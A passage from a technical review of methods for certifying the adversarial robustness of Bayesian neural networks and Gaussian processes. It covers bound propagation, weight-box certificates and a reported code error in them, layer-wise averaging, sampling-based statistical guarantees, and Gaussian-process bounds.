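4. Repeat with more boxes.

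In the example with $f(x) = wx$, four boxes give the following results.

| Range of $w$ | Range of outputs | Verdict | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.56 to 1.56 | safe | 0.451 |
| 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.04 to 2.28 | safe | 0.238 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.32 to 0.84 | undecided | 0.159 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.48 | unsafe | 0.092 |

The safe boxes add up to 0.690, and the unsafe box lowers the upper bound to 0.908. The true value of 0.773 lies between them. Splitting the undecided box would narrow the gap.

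For a deep network, step 2 computes ranges of values layer by layer. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, finds the smallest and largest value of each product of a weight and an input, then sums the smallest values for the lower limit and the largest for the upper limit. This treats all the worst cases as happening at once, so the ranges widen with each layer. Linear bound propagation replaces the fixed limits with linear functions of the inputs and weights, which usually gives tighter ranges but takes more computation.

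Decision robustness needs a bound on the averaged probability of the true class $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[p(c|x,w)\right] \;\ge\; \sum_i P(J_i)\,\min_{x'\in T,\; w\in J_i} p(c|x',w)$$

Here the $J_i$ are boxes that don't overlap. The bound counts networks outside the boxes as giving the true class zero probability, so it can't exceed the share of the posterior that the boxes cover.

HMC produces a list of networks, so giving each network its own zero-width box covers all the probability. The resulting certificate applies to the average of those networks, not to the exact posterior.

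### The reported certificates

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. The airborne collision task used 40 small BNNs, each with a hidden layer of 125 units, to advise an aircraft on which way to turn. The table gives the main results for BNNs trained with variational inference.

| Task | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 1.8 million cells covering all inputs | 74% of cells certified safe ($P_{\text{safe}} > 0.98$), 21% certified unsafe ($P_{\text{safe}} < 0.05$) |
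| Concrete strength | about 0.03 | $P_{\text{safe}} > 0.7$ for a typical input |
| Power-plant output | about 0.18 | $P_{\text{safe}} > 0.7$ for most inputs |
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 128 units | 0.075 | true class's lower bound averages above 0.5 |
| Traffic signs, two classes | 2/255 | 53.8% of 250 images certified correct |

They also proved that the MNIST network remained uncertain when it received images of clothing. No perturbation up to 0.06 could make it give any class a probability above 0.4, but they could not guarantee any limit for perturbations up to 0.10.

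The MNIST radius is a quarter of the conventional 0.3, and the traffic-sign radius is a quarter of the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. Both networks were trained against certified bounds, so their certificates aren't evidence that BNNs are inherently robust. This training reduced the traffic-sign network's test accuracy from 98% to 72% on a two-class problem, but without it the method couldn't certify a single image.

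A more basic problem with the variational certificates is that the reported figures can't follow from the method with the stated settings. The collision-avoidance runs used five boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of a sampled set of weights. Each box covers at most 98.76% of any one weight's distribution. The weights are independent, so these shares multiply, and with the roughly 5,000 weights that the paper gives for these networks, one box holds at most about $10^{-27}$ of the posterior. Five such boxes can't establish that $P_{\text{safe}}$ exceeds 0.98. The shortfall is far worse for the MNIST network, which has about 100,000 weights.

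*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) offers a likely explanation, an error in the code for a 2020 version of the method. The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities across weights within each box, then adds up the boxes. The code added up the boxes for each weight first, then multiplied across weights. With ten weights and two separate boxes that each cover half of every weight's distribution, the boxes hold $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, or 0.2%, of the posterior, but the faulty order gives 100%.

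Batten and colleagues asked two other researchers to check the code without telling them about the error, and both found it. This doesn't establish that the 2023 code had the same error, but the variational certificates are weak evidence until someone recomputes them. The HMC certificates don't depend on this calculation. Wicker and colleagues certified higher average lower bounds for HMC than for variational inference on collision avoidance, but that comparison relies on the doubtful variational certificates.

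### Larger boxes and narrow posteriors

Batten and colleagues also improved the method with two algorithms. The first keeps enlarging each box until the safety check fails, whereas the original method used one fixed size. The second also uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to enlarge the box further in directions that should keep the output safe. The first algorithm's bound can't be worse than the one from fixed boxes around the same samples. The researchers claim the same for the second, but its first box is already larger than the fixed one, so it could fail a check that the fixed box passes.

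They compared the methods on 50 MNIST images per network, using the corrected code and the same number of bound calculations for each method. The table gives the average certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, in per cent, for some of the networks.

| Hidden layers × units | Certified radius | Fixed boxes | Enlarged boxes | Gradient-guided boxes | Accuracy under PGD at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
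| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 | 40 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 | 36 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 16 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 2 × 50 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 | 70 |

The improvement is real, but the certified radii are 12 to 300 times smaller than the conventional radius. For a CIFAR-10 network, the paper lists a radius of 0, so the 35.6% figure applies only to predictions on unaltered images.

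The posteriors in the first four rows are also narrow, with standard deviations of about 0.00001. A box has to extend about 4.5 standard deviations in every direction to hold half the posterior of a network with 100,000 weights. That is easy when the standard deviation is 0.00001, but a BNN that narrow is almost a single network. With the 1 × 256 network, 89% of correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%, which is close to the yes-or-no result from an ordinary network.

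The method fails when the posterior is wide. The weights attached to an always-black pixel keep their prior distribution, which often has a standard deviation of 1, so the box must include values from −4.5 to 4.5 for each weight. If 600 pixels are always black and the attacker can raise each by 0.025, the range for one hidden unit grows by 67 in both directions. These random weights are supposed to protect a BNN, and their effects cancel in the true average, but they make the box certificates useless.

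### Averaging one layer at a time

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoid boxes of weights by averaging over the weights directly. They treat the layers as steps in a random process and work backwards from the output. Let $h$ be the softmax for classification, $\phi_k$ the activation function of layer $k$, and $W_k$ the random weights that follow it. Ignoring biases, the expected prediction given the values $z$ in a layer is

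$$V_K(z) = \mathbb{E}_{W_K}\left[h(W_K z)\right], \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{W_{k-1}}\left[V_k\left(\phi_k(W_{k-1}z)\right)\right]$$

and $V_0(x)$ is the BNN's averaged prediction. With Gaussian weights, the input to each hidden unit is Gaussian for any fixed $z$. If it has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output of a ReLU unit is

$$\mu\,\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$$

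where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The method encloses such functions between linear pieces and passes the bounds back to the previous layer.

This treats the combined effect of the 600 black pixels on a hidden unit as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.61, whereas the box allowed any value from −67 to 67. The bounds also cover the whole posterior. Adams and colleagues compare them with a 2021 method by Berrada and colleagues, which cuts off each weight's distribution at a few standard deviations. At three standard deviations, that method covers only 0.1% of the posterior for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units.

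They measured the largest radius within which they could prove that the BNN's decision stays the same, averaged over 100 test images. These networks had no adversarial training, so the results directly test whether BNNs are inherently robust.

| Dataset and network | Certified radius | Conventional attack radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 64 | 0.0150 | 0.3 | 20 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers of 64 | 0.0032 | 0.3 | 94 |
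| Fashion MNIST, one hidden layer of 64 | 0.0128 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Fashion MNIST, three hidden layers of 64 | 0.0015 | 0.1 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, three convolutional layers | 0.00011 | 0.031 | 285 |

Pixel values in an 8-bit image can't change by less than 1/255, or about 0.0039. The average certified radius on CIFAR-10 is about 1/36 of that, so it doesn't cover any altered 8-bit image.

These certificates don't settle the dispute about MNIST at a radius of 0.1. The certified radii are too small to show that BNNs are robust there, but a small certified radius doesn't show that they are vulnerable. The bounds shrink with depth partly because each layer adds another approximation. Adams and colleagues also didn't certify ordinary networks of the same size, so the results can't show whether Bayesian averaging helped.

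### Checking sampled networks one by one

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, accept a small chance of error in exchange for a method that needs no boxes. They sample networks from the posterior, use an existing verifier for ordinary networks to check whether each one is safe, and report the safe share. The estimate is within $\theta$ of the true probability, except with probability $\gamma$, if the number of samples satisfies

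$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

With $\theta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 0.075, the method requires 292 networks. A sharper bound cuts this to about 180 or fewer when the probability is close to 0 or 1. The number of networks doesn't depend on the number of weights, whereas the number of fixed-size boxes needed grows exponentially with it.

The verifier still has to check each sampled network, which limited the experiments. Cardelli and colleagues used a network with 512 hidden units to distinguish ones from sevens, and let the attacker change only one feature in each of two MNIST images. The share of sampled networks that were safe changed gradually with the perturbation radius for HMC and variational inference. For Monte Carlo dropout, it jumped from 1 to 0, as it would for an ordinary network.

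For whole images, FGSM and PGD attacks on each sampled network replaced the verifier. HMC did relatively well under strong attacks, but the statistical guarantee then covers only the share of networks that resist those attacks. The HMC paths were short, at five steps of 0.01, so the samples may have represented the posterior poorly.

### Guarantees for Gaussian processes

In Gaussian process regression, the posterior mean has an explicit formula, and there are no weights to enclose in boxes. In the earlier example with two data points, the mean is positive wherever the first coordinate is positive, so no perturbation smaller than 0.5 per coordinate can change its sign at $(0.5, 0)$. This certifies the decision exactly, even though 6% of the sampled functions have the wrong sign at that point before any perturbation.

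Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, bound the behaviour of the sampled functions with the Borell–TIS inequality. If $g$ is a Gaussian process with mean zero on $T$ and its standard deviation there is at most $s$, then

$$P\left(\sup_{x\in T} g(x) > \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{x\in T} g(x)\right] + u\right) \le e^{-u^2/2s^2}$$

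For example, let $g$ be the random part of the drop in a function's value when the attacker moves the input. If the expected largest drop is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.1, the probability of a drop above 0.6 is at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. The inequality covers every input in $T$, so it doesn't require a search for the worst one.

Classification is harder because the posterior is no longer Gaussian. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019) bound the smallest and largest class probability over $T$ in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*. They tested the bounds on a synthetic dataset, spam detection and part of MNIST, and their results suggest that more accurate posteriors are more robust. This agrees with HMC's better results compared with variational inference, though Bekasov and Murray found a case where a richer approximation was easier to fool. *Adversarial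 Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) covers regression and classification in one framework, with formulas for most kernels used in practice.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound that holds over the entire input domain, whereas the other methods certify one test point at a time. The bound limits an attacker's ability to turn a confident classification into a confident error, which is close to Gal and Smith's definition of an adversarial example. It doesn't rule out low-confidence errors.

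To connect these guarantees to BNNs, the 2018 paper uses the infinite-width limit to study a deep network on MNIST. The bound is proven for the Gaussian process, but it is only an estimate for a finite network, which approximates that process. Cardelli and colleagues acknowledged a year later that nobody can compute the approximation error.
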